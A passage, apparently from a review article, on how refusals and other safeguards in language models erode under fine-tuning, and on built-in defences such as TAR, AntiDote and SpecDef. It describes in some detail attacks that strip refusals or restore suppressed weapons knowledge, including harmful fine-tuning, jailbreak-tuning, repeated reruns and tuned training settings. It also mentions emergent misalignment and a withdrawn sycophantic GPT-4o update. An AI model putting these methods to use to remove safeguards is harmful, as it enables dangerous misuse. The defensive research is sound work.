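A refusal could depend, as SafeAnchor assumes, on combinations of weights rather than individual ones. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether such combinations are specific to safety, using five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, then extracted the subspace spanned by the directions that accounted for most of the difference. If this subspace were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should disturb it more than harmless fine-tuning does.

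The subspace contained about the same share of the change in weights whether the team fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers. The team then kept only the part of each change that lay in the subspace. This preserved more of the new mathematical skill than keeping an equal part in random directions, but it also preserved more of the new harmfulness. The difference was sometimes small. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B scored 3.66 out of 5 for harmfulness with the main directions and 3.56 with random ones.

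They also tested a filter that a provider would want to use. After fine-tuning on a mixture that was one fifth harmful, they removed the part of the weight change that lay in the subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Compared with removing random directions, the targeted filter reduced accuracy more and harmfulness at about the same rate. No single layer separated harmfulness from accuracy any better. The team concluded that these are simply the directions in which weight changes have large effects of any kind.

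This is strong evidence against finding a safety subspace by looking for the largest changes that safety training made. It is weaker evidence against methods such as SafeAnchor, which look for the directions to which the safety loss is most sensitive, because those need not be the directions that safety training changed most. Protecting a direction that serves several purposes can still preserve refusals, though it will make some new skills harder to learn.

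Ponkshe and colleagues found the same overlap in the models' internal activity. Harmful prompts sometimes shared more of their main directions with mathematics prompts than with other harmful prompts. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts, partway through a reply, the marker that opens the assistant's turn and reads the activity there. It reports that a simple linear test on this activity can separate harmful from harmless text very well, which seems to contradict Ponkshe's finding. However, the signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply, where Ponkshe's team had looked.

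The two measures can also give conflicting results on the same data. Suppose two harmful prompts produce activity (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and two harmless ones produce (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Almost all the variation in both pairs lies along the first coordinate, so their main directions overlap completely. Yet the sign of the second coordinate perfectly separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. A direction that accounts for little of a model's activity could therefore still carry a clear signal of harm.

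However, a component that detects harm does not necessarily cause refusals. In Wei's experiments, more than half of the attention heads (components that move information between words) could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Deleting the most accurate heads weakened refusals less than deleting the weights on the team's list, for the same loss of general ability.

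### A narrow safe region

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same difference between the weights before and after safety training, which they treat as a single alignment direction. A model stays safe when they push its weights a long way in this direction, but becomes unsafe after a short push in a direction taken from harmful fine-tuning. They describe the safe region as a narrow basin that extends along the alignment direction.

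Their method penalises the part of each weight change that lies outside the alignment direction:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert C_\perp\,\Delta W \rVert^2$$

where $C_\perp$ extracts that part. With one fifth of the data harmful, 6.0% of the answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 46.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the customer's task hardly changed.

AsFT works well in these tests, but the explanation for it is less secure. Yang and colleagues support it with cosines, which measure how closely two directions agree, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The average cosine with the alignment direction was 0.0006 for harmful fine-tuning and 0.0085 for random directions. They take the lower number as a sign that harm lies specifically in the perpendicular directions. But both numbers are close to zero, as expected in a space with billions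 of dimensions, where almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The perpendicular directions also include most harmless changes. AsFT may therefore work partly by limiting change in general, which keeps the model close to where it started.

AsFT is compatible with Ponkshe's finding that harmful changes inside the alignment subspace are especially effective, despite the apparent conflict, because a subspace contains more than one direction. Suppose safety training raised one weight by 2 and another by 1. A harmful change that raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 2 is perpendicular to the alignment direction, since 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, but it still lies within the subspace that the two weights span.

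### Damage without opposing gradients

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine between the gradients of fine-tuning and safety training. It was 0.02 for harmless data, which means practically no conflict, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. If harmless fine-tuning wears refusals away by interference, one might expect a negative cosine for harmless data too.

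These numbers fit the distinction between forgetting and removal, but they don't mean that harmless data is safe. A gradient describes only the slope at the present weights. For a small step $\Delta$, the change in the safety loss is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx \nabla L_{\text{safe}} \cdot \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

where $H$ is the curvature. After thorough safety training the slope is close to zero, and the second term can do all the damage. If the safety loss is $9\theta^2/2$ and the weight is at 0, there is no slope for another gradient to oppose, yet moving the weight by 0.5 in either direction raises the loss by 1.125. This second term is the one that EWC estimates with the Fisher information. The choice of task may matter as well. SafeGrad's default harmless task was labelling film reviews, which did little damage in Alssum and colleagues'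 experiments either.

SafeGrad, by Yi and colleagues, removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient, much as A-GEM does. It then adds the safety gradient, which it computes by comparing the model's answers to safety prompts with the original model's answers. As the share of harmful data rose from 5% to 25%, SafeGrad's harmful score stayed between 3.3% and 4.4%, while the score for mixing in safety examples rose from 3.1% to 37.5%. A-GEM did noticeably worse than SafeGrad against poisoned data in tests by Alssum and colleagues. The setups differ, but the comparison suggests that much of SafeGrad's result comes from the added rehearsal and not only from removing the opposing part of the gradient.

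A very small experiment from June 2026 illustrates how damage to safety training can build up before it shows in a model's behavior. An independent researcher trained a toy transformer to perform a simple task and refuse certain inputs, then trained it on something unrelated. In three nearly identical runs, refusal collapsed after 210, 300 and 2,000 steps. The margin between the model's scores for refusing and for complying shrank much more smoothly, halving roughly every 40 to 150 steps.

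This is plausible because a model can lose most of its margin and still refuse nearly every time. If it chooses between two options, a margin of 10 gives compliance a probability of about 0.005%, a margin of 5 gives 0.7%, and a margin of 2.5 gives 7.6%. But the experiment used a toy model with one artificial refusal rule, and the researcher noticed the smooth decay only after the fact. The result gives providers a reason to track such margins during fine-tuning, but it is not yet evidence about how large models lose their refusals.

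### Routes around a protected part

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, published in April, give a mathematical reason why partial protection can fail. A layer multiplies its input $h$ by its weights $W$ and applies a fixed function $f$. If fine-tuning changes both, the change in the layer's output is approximately

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot \big(W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0\big)$$

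where $W_0$ and $h_0$ are the original values. Freezing the weights removes the second term but not the first. If a frozen weight of 2 used to receive an input of 1 and now receives −1, its contribution changes from 2 to −2. Holding the activity constant on a set of harmful prompts has the opposite weakness, since the weights can still change in ways that matter for other prompts.

The argument against protecting weights alone applies only when some weights remain free to change, as they do in importance weighting. If every weight stayed the same, the activity for a given prompt could not change, because each layer's input comes from the layers before it and the first layer's input is the prompt. Peng and colleagues combine both kinds of constraint by restricting weight changes to directions that hardly affect the response to known harmful prompts and penalising changes in selected internal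 features. Across four models, the combination gave lower harmful scores than the other methods they tried.

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides the best evidence that training can get around a restriction. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving wrong financial advice, starts to behave badly in general. Emergent misalignment is a new disposition rather than a loss of refusals, but the experiment is unusually careful about cause and effect.

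The pair used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's internal activity as tens of thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. They looked for features that changed during the bad training, and kept those that could produce misalignment in the original model when turned up or down and also reduce it in the misaligned one. This left 20 features. During new training they penalised movement in the bad direction only. For a feature $z$ that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

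$$\max(0,\ z - z_{\text{original}})^2$$

After one pass through the financial data, ordinary training produced misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated test prompts. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, though 12% of the answers became incoherent. A more moderate penalty on the same 20 features, tested with six kinds of bad data, reduced misalignment by 93% on average, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour almost as well as without the penalty. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, so the choice of features mattered.

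With more passes through the data, the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. The penalty acted on layer 20 of 32, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether the later layers had learned to work around it. Misalignment still returned when they froze all the later layers, but it disappeared when they replaced the activity at layer 20 with that of the original model for each word generated. The signal causing the misalignment was therefore already present at layer 20, in a form that the 20 penalised features did not capture. A new search found further features there that could steer the model, and penalising the old and new ones together kept misalignment consistently lower.

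This result means that a provider cannot safely rely indefinitely on a list of protected features computed before release. It can repeat the search during long fine-tuning runs and extend the list, as well as test the model's answers.

The freezing experiments are even more discouraging for open-weight models. A frozen weight is the extreme case of a consolidated synapse, since no amount of training changes it. Even if a developer could publish a model with two thirds of its weights permanently frozen, an attacker could still train the rest. In Wei's test, training only the remaining third on fifty ordinary instructions removed most of the refusals.

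## Attack tests on open-weight models and their built-in defences

A developer cannot stop others from changing the weights it publishes, but several research groups have looked for weights that work normally in everyday use and are hard to fine-tune for harm. These defences usually held in the groups' own tests. When other researchers attacked the defended models more thoroughly, they removed most of the safeguards. The defence that held up best had badly damaged the model's general ability. Some defences did help against weak attacks, which is useful to people who download a model and want to keep its safeguards.

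### Why the protection has to be in the weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests and answers, ban customers and withdraw a bad version. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies. It can publish filters with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can delete the filters. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also rules out access controls for open-weight models.

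An attacker can leave out rehearsal, penalties on weight changes and later repairs, so only the defences that the developer builds into the weights before release matter here. Casper and colleagues do not expect even these defences to last, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. A built-in defence can only increase the work an attacker has to do, so a test needs to measure that work.

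### How TAR works

The best-known built-in defence is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) assumes an attacker who can change the weights freely but has only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. An attacker with enough computing power for a large part of the original pretraining could instead train a model without safeguards.

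The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard. For refusals, this is the usual safety training. For dangerous knowledge, the team trained the model to respond to text on the subject with random internal activity, which makes it perform badly on questions about that subject. Neither safeguard has to resist fine-tuning at this stage. The developer then trains the model against simulated attacks, and each round has five steps:

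1. The program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, using an attack drawn at random from a prepared set. This is the inner loop.
2. It measures how much of the safeguard the copy has lost and computes the slope of that loss.
3. It discards the copy but keeps the slope, averaged over several attacks.
4. It computes a second slope on harmless text, to preserve the model's general ability.
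5. It moves the original weights a little way down both slopes and begins the next round. This is the outer loop.

The team ran 750 rounds for dangerous knowledge and 100 for refusals. In one formula, TAR looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

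Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the safeguard is still working there. The two constants $\lambda$ set the balance between resistance and ability. The second loss is

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting harmless text $x$, and $h_\theta(x)$ and $h_{\theta_0}(x)$ are the model's internal activity now and before the simulated attacks began.

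The hard part is using a slope measured after the attack to improve the weights from before it. An exact calculation would trace how a small change in the starting weights alters all 64 steps, which would take a great deal of computation for a large model. TAR instead assumes that any change to the starting weights changes the final weights by the same amount.

This can be a crude approximation. Suppose an attack trains a single weight towards 1 and closes a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. After 64 steps, a change in the starting value has shrunk to $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%, of its original size, but the approximation treats it as if it had not shrunk at all. No starting point could resist this attack, because the weight ends up very near 1 wherever it began. TAR can work only if the loss landscape of a real model is more complicated and has starting points from which ordinary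 training fails.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ also matters. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding entropy than by maximising the attacker's own loss. Rewarding entropy trains the attacked copy to spread its probability over many possible next words, and this eventually disrupted the simulated attack over its whole length. When they maximised the attacker's loss instead, it rose sharply in the first few steps and then quickly fell again. For refusals, they used a loss that compares the probabilities of a refusal and a harmful answer.

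### Metaplasticity without a new learning rule

Like metaplasticity, TAR makes something learned earlier harder to overwrite. But the attacker still chooses the learning rule, and TAR works by setting the model's starting weights so that the usual rules make slow progress from them.

A small example shows that weights alone can slow fine-tuning. Suppose a harmful answer depends on the product of two weights, $a \times b$, and fine-tuning tries to raise the product from 0 to 1 by minimising $(ab - 1)^2/2$. If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises both $a$ and the product to 0.1. If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 0.01, the model gives the same answers at first, but one step raises $a$ only to 0.001 and the product to 0.00001. The value of $b$ acts like a hidden state that sets how quickly $a$ changes, and it is included in any copy of the weights file.

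The protection is easy to remove in this case. An attacker can multiply $b$ by 100 before training, which doesn't change the model's answers while $a$ is 0. An optimiser such as Adam, which compensates for small slopes, would also remove most of the delay. A large network offers many obstacles that are less obvious, and how much they could delay training in general is a mathematical question. TAR searches for such obstacles by trial against particular attacks, so its success against other attacks has to be tested.

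A metaplastic synapse resists change in general, whereas TAR is meant to obstruct only harmful fine-tuning. That selectivity would suit an open-weight model well, because most people who retrain one want to teach it something harmless.

### The first results for TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer weapons. They subjected Llama-3-8B-Instruct to up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares three conditions: TAR, an earlier method of suppressing knowledge called RMU, and no defence. Random guessing would score 25%, and "general accuracy" is the score on unrelated subjects before any attack.

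| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | General accuracy, no defence | General accuracy, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On average, the attacks restored most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had suppressed. However, TAR lowered general accuracy by about 11 points.

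Even in its original evaluation, TAR did much less to protect refusals, the safety behaviour most developers rely on. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against LoRA and similar methods, and against some learning rates that the simulated attacks did not include. They expected that developers could fix such gaps by adding the missing attacks to the training set, but an attacker needs to find only one gap that the developer missed.

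### Booster, RSN-Tune and AntiDote

Booster also acts before release, penalising the slope of the loss on harmful answers during safety training so that a step of harmful fine-tuning should have less effect. RSN-Tune is closer to importance weighting because it focuses on neurons that appear to be specific to safety. The freezing experiments give some reason to doubt that focusing on these neurons is enough.

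Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, replaced TAR's simulated fine-tuning with a second neural network that plays the attacker. This network reads the model's internal activity on a harmful request and immediately produces a set of LoRA weights designed to make the model comply. Training alternates between the two sides. The attacking network first learns to produce more damaging weights, and then the model learns to refuse even when those weights are in place. For a request $x$, the model minimises

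$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\pi_{\text{adv}}(y_s \mid x) - \pi_{\text{adv}}(y_h \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ is the log-probability that the attacked model gives to an answer, $y_s$ is a refusal and $y_h$ a harmful answer. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the attacked model finds both answers equally likely, the loss is 0.69, and if the refusal leads by 3, it is 0.05. The attacking network trains on the same comparison with the two answers swapped.

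This design avoids TAR's approximation because the program can calculate exactly how the attack depends on the model's activity. The program also removes the attacking weights before it trains the model on harmless tasks, so the goals of safety and ability interfere less with each other.

Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights. After fine-tuning on data that was one fifth harmful, undefended models gave unsafe answers in 31.5% to 44.2% of cases. The rate was 24.1% to 33.0% with TAR, 8.1% to 13.5% with Booster and 5.1% to 9.8% with AntiDote. AntiDote had the lowest rate on nine of the ten models, and accuracy on the harmless tasks barely fell. The team also tried 52 attacks, including jailbreak prompts. Booster and TAR did slightly better than AntiDote against a few of them, such as requests framed as hypothetical.

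These are good results against a rather mild attack. Four fifths of the fine-tuning data was harmless, which is closer to a poisoned customer dataset than to what an attacker with full control of the data would use. The rates for undefended models were also fairly low, though this may be partly because half of the test prompts were harmless. Booster also did well in this comparison but made almost no difference in a tougher test, which is a further reason for caution.

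### TamperBench

That test was TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues published in February 2026. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added by other researchers. It applies nine attacks to each model. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters its internal activity as it runs.

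For each pairing of a model with an attack, the team automatically searched 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. A competent attacker would do roughly the same, which is the main reason to trust these results over those from a few fixed attacks.

The worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with jailbreak prompts. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.84 for that form of jailbreak-tuning.

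Larger models were no safer. In a smaller set of trials, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after one kind of harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

If ordinary safety training consolidated itself, chat models should resist harmful fine-tuning better than models that had only been pretrained. Qwen3 chat models did, by a modest margin. Llama 3 chat models, which had received substantial safety training, were more harmful after the attacks than their pretrained counterparts. They refused about as often but gave higher-quality harmful answers. Ordinary safety training therefore does not dependably protect a model against harmful fine-tuning.

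#### Models with defences

Among the five defended models, only TAR's had clearly lower worst-case harmfulness than undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its highest harmfulness score was 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but the loss was still severe when a more lenient grader raised TAR's score to 0.24.

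TAR's measured protection depends on the grader. With a second automatic grader, the average over the harmful attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model, a much larger gap than with the first. Either way, StrongREJECT marks down vague answers, so a model that has lost much of its ability may look less willing to help with harmful requests than it is. The cap on lost ability doesn't correct for this, because it starts from the damaged model's own score. An attacker who wants a capable model would also have little reason to start with the TAR model.

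Another defence, called CRL, trains a model to keep its internal activity on harmful text distinct from its activity on harmless text. It lowered the average score after fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after harmful attacks was 0.85 with or without it.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, each to the same three models, using the settings the original papers recommended. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were defended with Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune or SDD, their average harmfulness score after harmful attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended average. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two more defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, and average harmfulness after the attacks was still 0.70 or more.

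#### A weaker attack

Many of these defences had a more limited purpose, so the team also tried a much shorter attack in which very little of the data was harmful. This time they tuned the defences' settings too. Booster lowered the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The same defences failed against the full attack, where every score was at least 0.82.

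The weak attack resembles a business fine-tuning a downloaded model on data that contains a few bad examples. For such a business, a built-in defence has an advantage over rehearsal because it works even if nobody adds safety examples to the training data. Since the results are uneven, a developer would still have to test the defence on its own model.

TamperBench covers defences that make a model refuse. Hossain and colleagues left out safeguards that rely on the model lacking certain knowledge, such as filtering the pretraining data, so their results provide little evidence about those.

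### Why first reports and retests differ

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated how a defence can pass its developers' tests and fail soon afterwards in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They studied TAR, as used to restrict biological knowledge, and RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful questions towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

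#### Chance

RepNoise's test code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so the same attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. They also repeated three attacks on TAR that had failed or only partly succeeded in the original tests. In each case, the best of five runs raised the model's accuracy on the biology questions above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

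The originally reported numbers fell within the range of the new runs, so the developers' measurements were not wrong. But an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result. If an attack works one time in five, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five attempts and 89% in ten.

#### Details of the attack

Replacing the developers' training code with a widely used program made the attacks on both defences more reliable. A small change to the learning rate schedule also made an attack on TAR more reliable.

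The second result led to a likely explanation of how TAR works. At the start of an attack on the defended model, the gradients became extremely large and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that this caused oversized training steps, which damaged the model. When they made the start of training more stable, the jump mostly disappeared and the knowledge came back. If they are right, TAR had found a starting point from which common training settings fail. This is much weaker protection than a starting point from which learning is slow under any settings. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss specifically to avoid protection that lasts only for the first few steps.

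#### Averages

An earlier version of the TAR paper reported an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variations of fine-tuning on the same dataset, and only two used LoRA, which the developers had found effective. Such an average can hide a complete failure. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% accuracy, the guessing rate, and two restored it to 70%, the average would be about 28%, but an attacker who tried all of them would get the model with 70%. Averages are more informative about accidental damage, provided the attacks resemble what ordinary users do.

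#### Suppressed knowledge

Qi and colleagues found that models treated with TAR and RepNoise retained much of the harmful information these methods were supposed to remove. The first published TAR model scored 25% on the biology questions in the standard test, but more than 45% when the same questions were put in its usual chat format. A second version no longer had this problem but was overcautious about harmless biology. Fine-tuning it on general biology text, which should not have contained the missing information, restored most of its score. RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples.

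In these models, the defence blocked the usual way to reach the knowledge but left the knowledge in place, much as the mice seemed to have forgotten their fear until researchers activated the right cells. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav got past defences of this kind without any fine-tuning, as described in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

#### How large the gap is

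According to Casper and colleagues' summary of the record up to early 2026, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defences in outside tests have withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Comparing examples with steps exaggerates the gap, because a step usually processes a batch of examples. For instance, 300 steps with 32 examples each would use 9,600 examples. In some cases, though, the units match. The earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, and the later one claims hundreds.

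Even 5,000 fine-tuning steps might not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data could cost more, but they consider it unclear how much this would deter attackers.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence is meant to withstand, as makers of safes do, rather than concluding that such defences are worthless. One standard rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable rating for a model would specify the attack methods, the computing power and the number of attempts, and give the worst result along with the average. TamperBench's search comes closer to this than most developers' tests of their own defences.

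### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss without its refusals

A developer can also decide whether to release a model by assuming that its safeguards will fail. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked the model using its own best training methods. The company assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

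They first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where they thought extra training might create a serious danger.

They compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. In biology, the retrained model was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal tests and worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two were about equal on average. The retrained model was also weaker than o3 in cybersecurity. Compared with open-weight models already available, it was at most a little more capable in biology. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

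Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training but tested other open-weight models largely as they were. The other models' worst case was probably higher than measured, so the comparison probably overstates the risk added by gpt-oss. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and most of the biology tests measured related knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

This approach does not rely on refusals to stop a determined attacker, so it needs no tamper resistance. The reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, so it does not extend to later, stronger open-weight models. Each of those would need its own test, and few developers seem to run one. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

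## Mathematical limits on making released weights hard to train

A file of weights cannot contain a learning rule, but it does determine the loss surface on which later training starts. A developer can therefore publish weights from which ordinary training is extremely slow or breaks down. This is the closest a released model comes to having a synapse of low plasticity. The approach works well against people who use standard training programs, but an attacker who understands it can provably restore fast training by making the model several times larger.

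### How curvature sets the number of steps

Suppose a loss depends on two weights and curves a million times more sharply in one than in the other:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1{,}000{,}000\,x^2 + y^2\right)$$

The minimum is at $x = y = 0$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - 1{,}000{,}000\,\eta$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta$ at every step. If $\eta$ is above 0.000002, $x$ overshoots the minimum by more each time and training diverges. At $\eta = 0.000001$, $x$ reaches zero in one step, but $y$ loses only a millionth of its error per step. Cutting the error in $y$ to 1% takes

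$$\frac{\ln 100}{0.000001} \approx 4.6 \text{ million steps}$$

If we measure $x$ in units a thousand times smaller, the task stays the same, but both curvatures become 1, a learning rate of 1 is safe, and training finishes in one step.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build a defence on this effect in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They treat tamper resistance as convergence-rate control, which means changing the released weights so that harmful fine-tuning needs more steps. Their analysis uses a constant $L$, the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the weights move. $L$ is at least as large as the greatest curvature. The best fixed learning rate for plain gradient descent is $1/L$, and training diverges above $2/L$.

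They cite two standard bounds on the number of steps $k$. To reach a point where the slope is no larger than $\epsilon$, plain gradient descent needs at most about

$$k = \frac{L^2\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the point that training is heading for. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds momentum, brings it within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after

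$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps. Raising $L$ a hundredfold multiplies the bound for plain gradient descent by 10,000 and the bound for Nesterov's method by about 10. A better optimiser reduces the effect of curvature but does not remove it.

Both bounds give a number of steps that is sufficient, but an attacker may need fewer. In the example above, with a starting error of 1 in $y$ and none in $x$, the bound for plain gradient descent is $10^{16}$ steps, although 4.6 million suffice. Nesterov's method is guaranteed to reach the target within about 200,000 steps. No method that uses only gradients can guarantee a much better rate for every convex loss, but a particular fine-tuning task may be much easier than the worst case. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect slow training, but experiments are needed to measure how slow it is.

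The bounds also contain the distance $\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert$, which a developer could try to increase. Rosati and colleagues see little promise in this, because a pretrained model usually starts close to weights that solve the new task. They also don't expect much from trapping training in a bad local minimum. Such minima seem to be rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and random noise during training can move the weights out of them. Curvature is the remaining quantity that a developer could try to change.

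### How SpecDef raises the curvature

A developer cannot directly compute all the curvatures of a large model, but the weight matrices give a usable lower limit. A matrix stretches some inputs more than others, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches along its main directions. Rosati and colleagues show that if part of the table of second derivatives, $H$, is a product $ABC$ in which $B$ is a weight matrix, then

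$$\sigma_{\max}(H) \ \ge\ c\,\sigma_{\max}(B)$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value, and $c$ depends on $A$, $C$ and how well the three matrices align. Standard network designs have parts of this form. Unless the alignment is very poor, a larger singular value in one weight matrix means a larger curvature somewhere in the model. In small three-layer networks, raising the largest singular value of the middle matrix from 1 to 1,000 raised the largest curvature of the output from about 1.5 to 580 on average.

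Their method, SpecDef (spectral deformation), does this without changing the model's answers. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a factor $\alpha$ and inserts a new layer beside each to divide by the same factor. It runs once, before release, and needs no harmful data or extra training. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B takes less than 15 seconds.

Suppose a signal of 1 passes through a weight of 1 in a network. SpecDef with $\alpha = 1{,}000$ replaces that weight with two weights, 1,000 followed by 0.001, which leaves the output unchanged. But the output is now a thousand times as sensitive to changes in the second weight as it was to changes in the original. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature for the second weight is 1,000², or one million. Weights that SpecDef left alone may still have a curvature of about 1. As in the two-weight example,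 the inflated path limits the learning rate, so the rest of the network hardly changes.

SpecDef's effect resembles metaplasticity, since two models with identical answers can differ greatly in how readily they learn, but the mechanism is nearly the reverse. A consolidated synapse resists change because it barely responds to an event, whereas SpecDef makes a few weights so sensitive that any ordinary training step overshoots and ruins the model.

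Adam moves each weight by very roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the slope, so it would cancel a simple reduction in the slopes. It does not solve this problem, because at a learning rate of 0.00001, a single step can change a compensating weight of 0.001 by 1%, one of 0.0001 by 10%, and one of 0.000001 by ten times its own value. An attacker can lower the learning rate until the steps are safe again, but then the other weights learn too slowly, and sufficiently small changes disappear when rounded. In practice, many language models stop learning at rates below about 0.000001.

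### Tests of SpecDef and earlier defences

Rosati and colleagues first tested ten earlier defences against relearning. They trained each model on 1,020 of the biology questions in WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, and tested it on 255 others. An attack succeeded if accuracy passed 60% within 510 steps without the model collapsing, which they defined as a doubling of its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text). The table gives the average number of steps over three runs for some of the models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1 with 8 billion weights. ELM, RMU and GradDiff are unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model.

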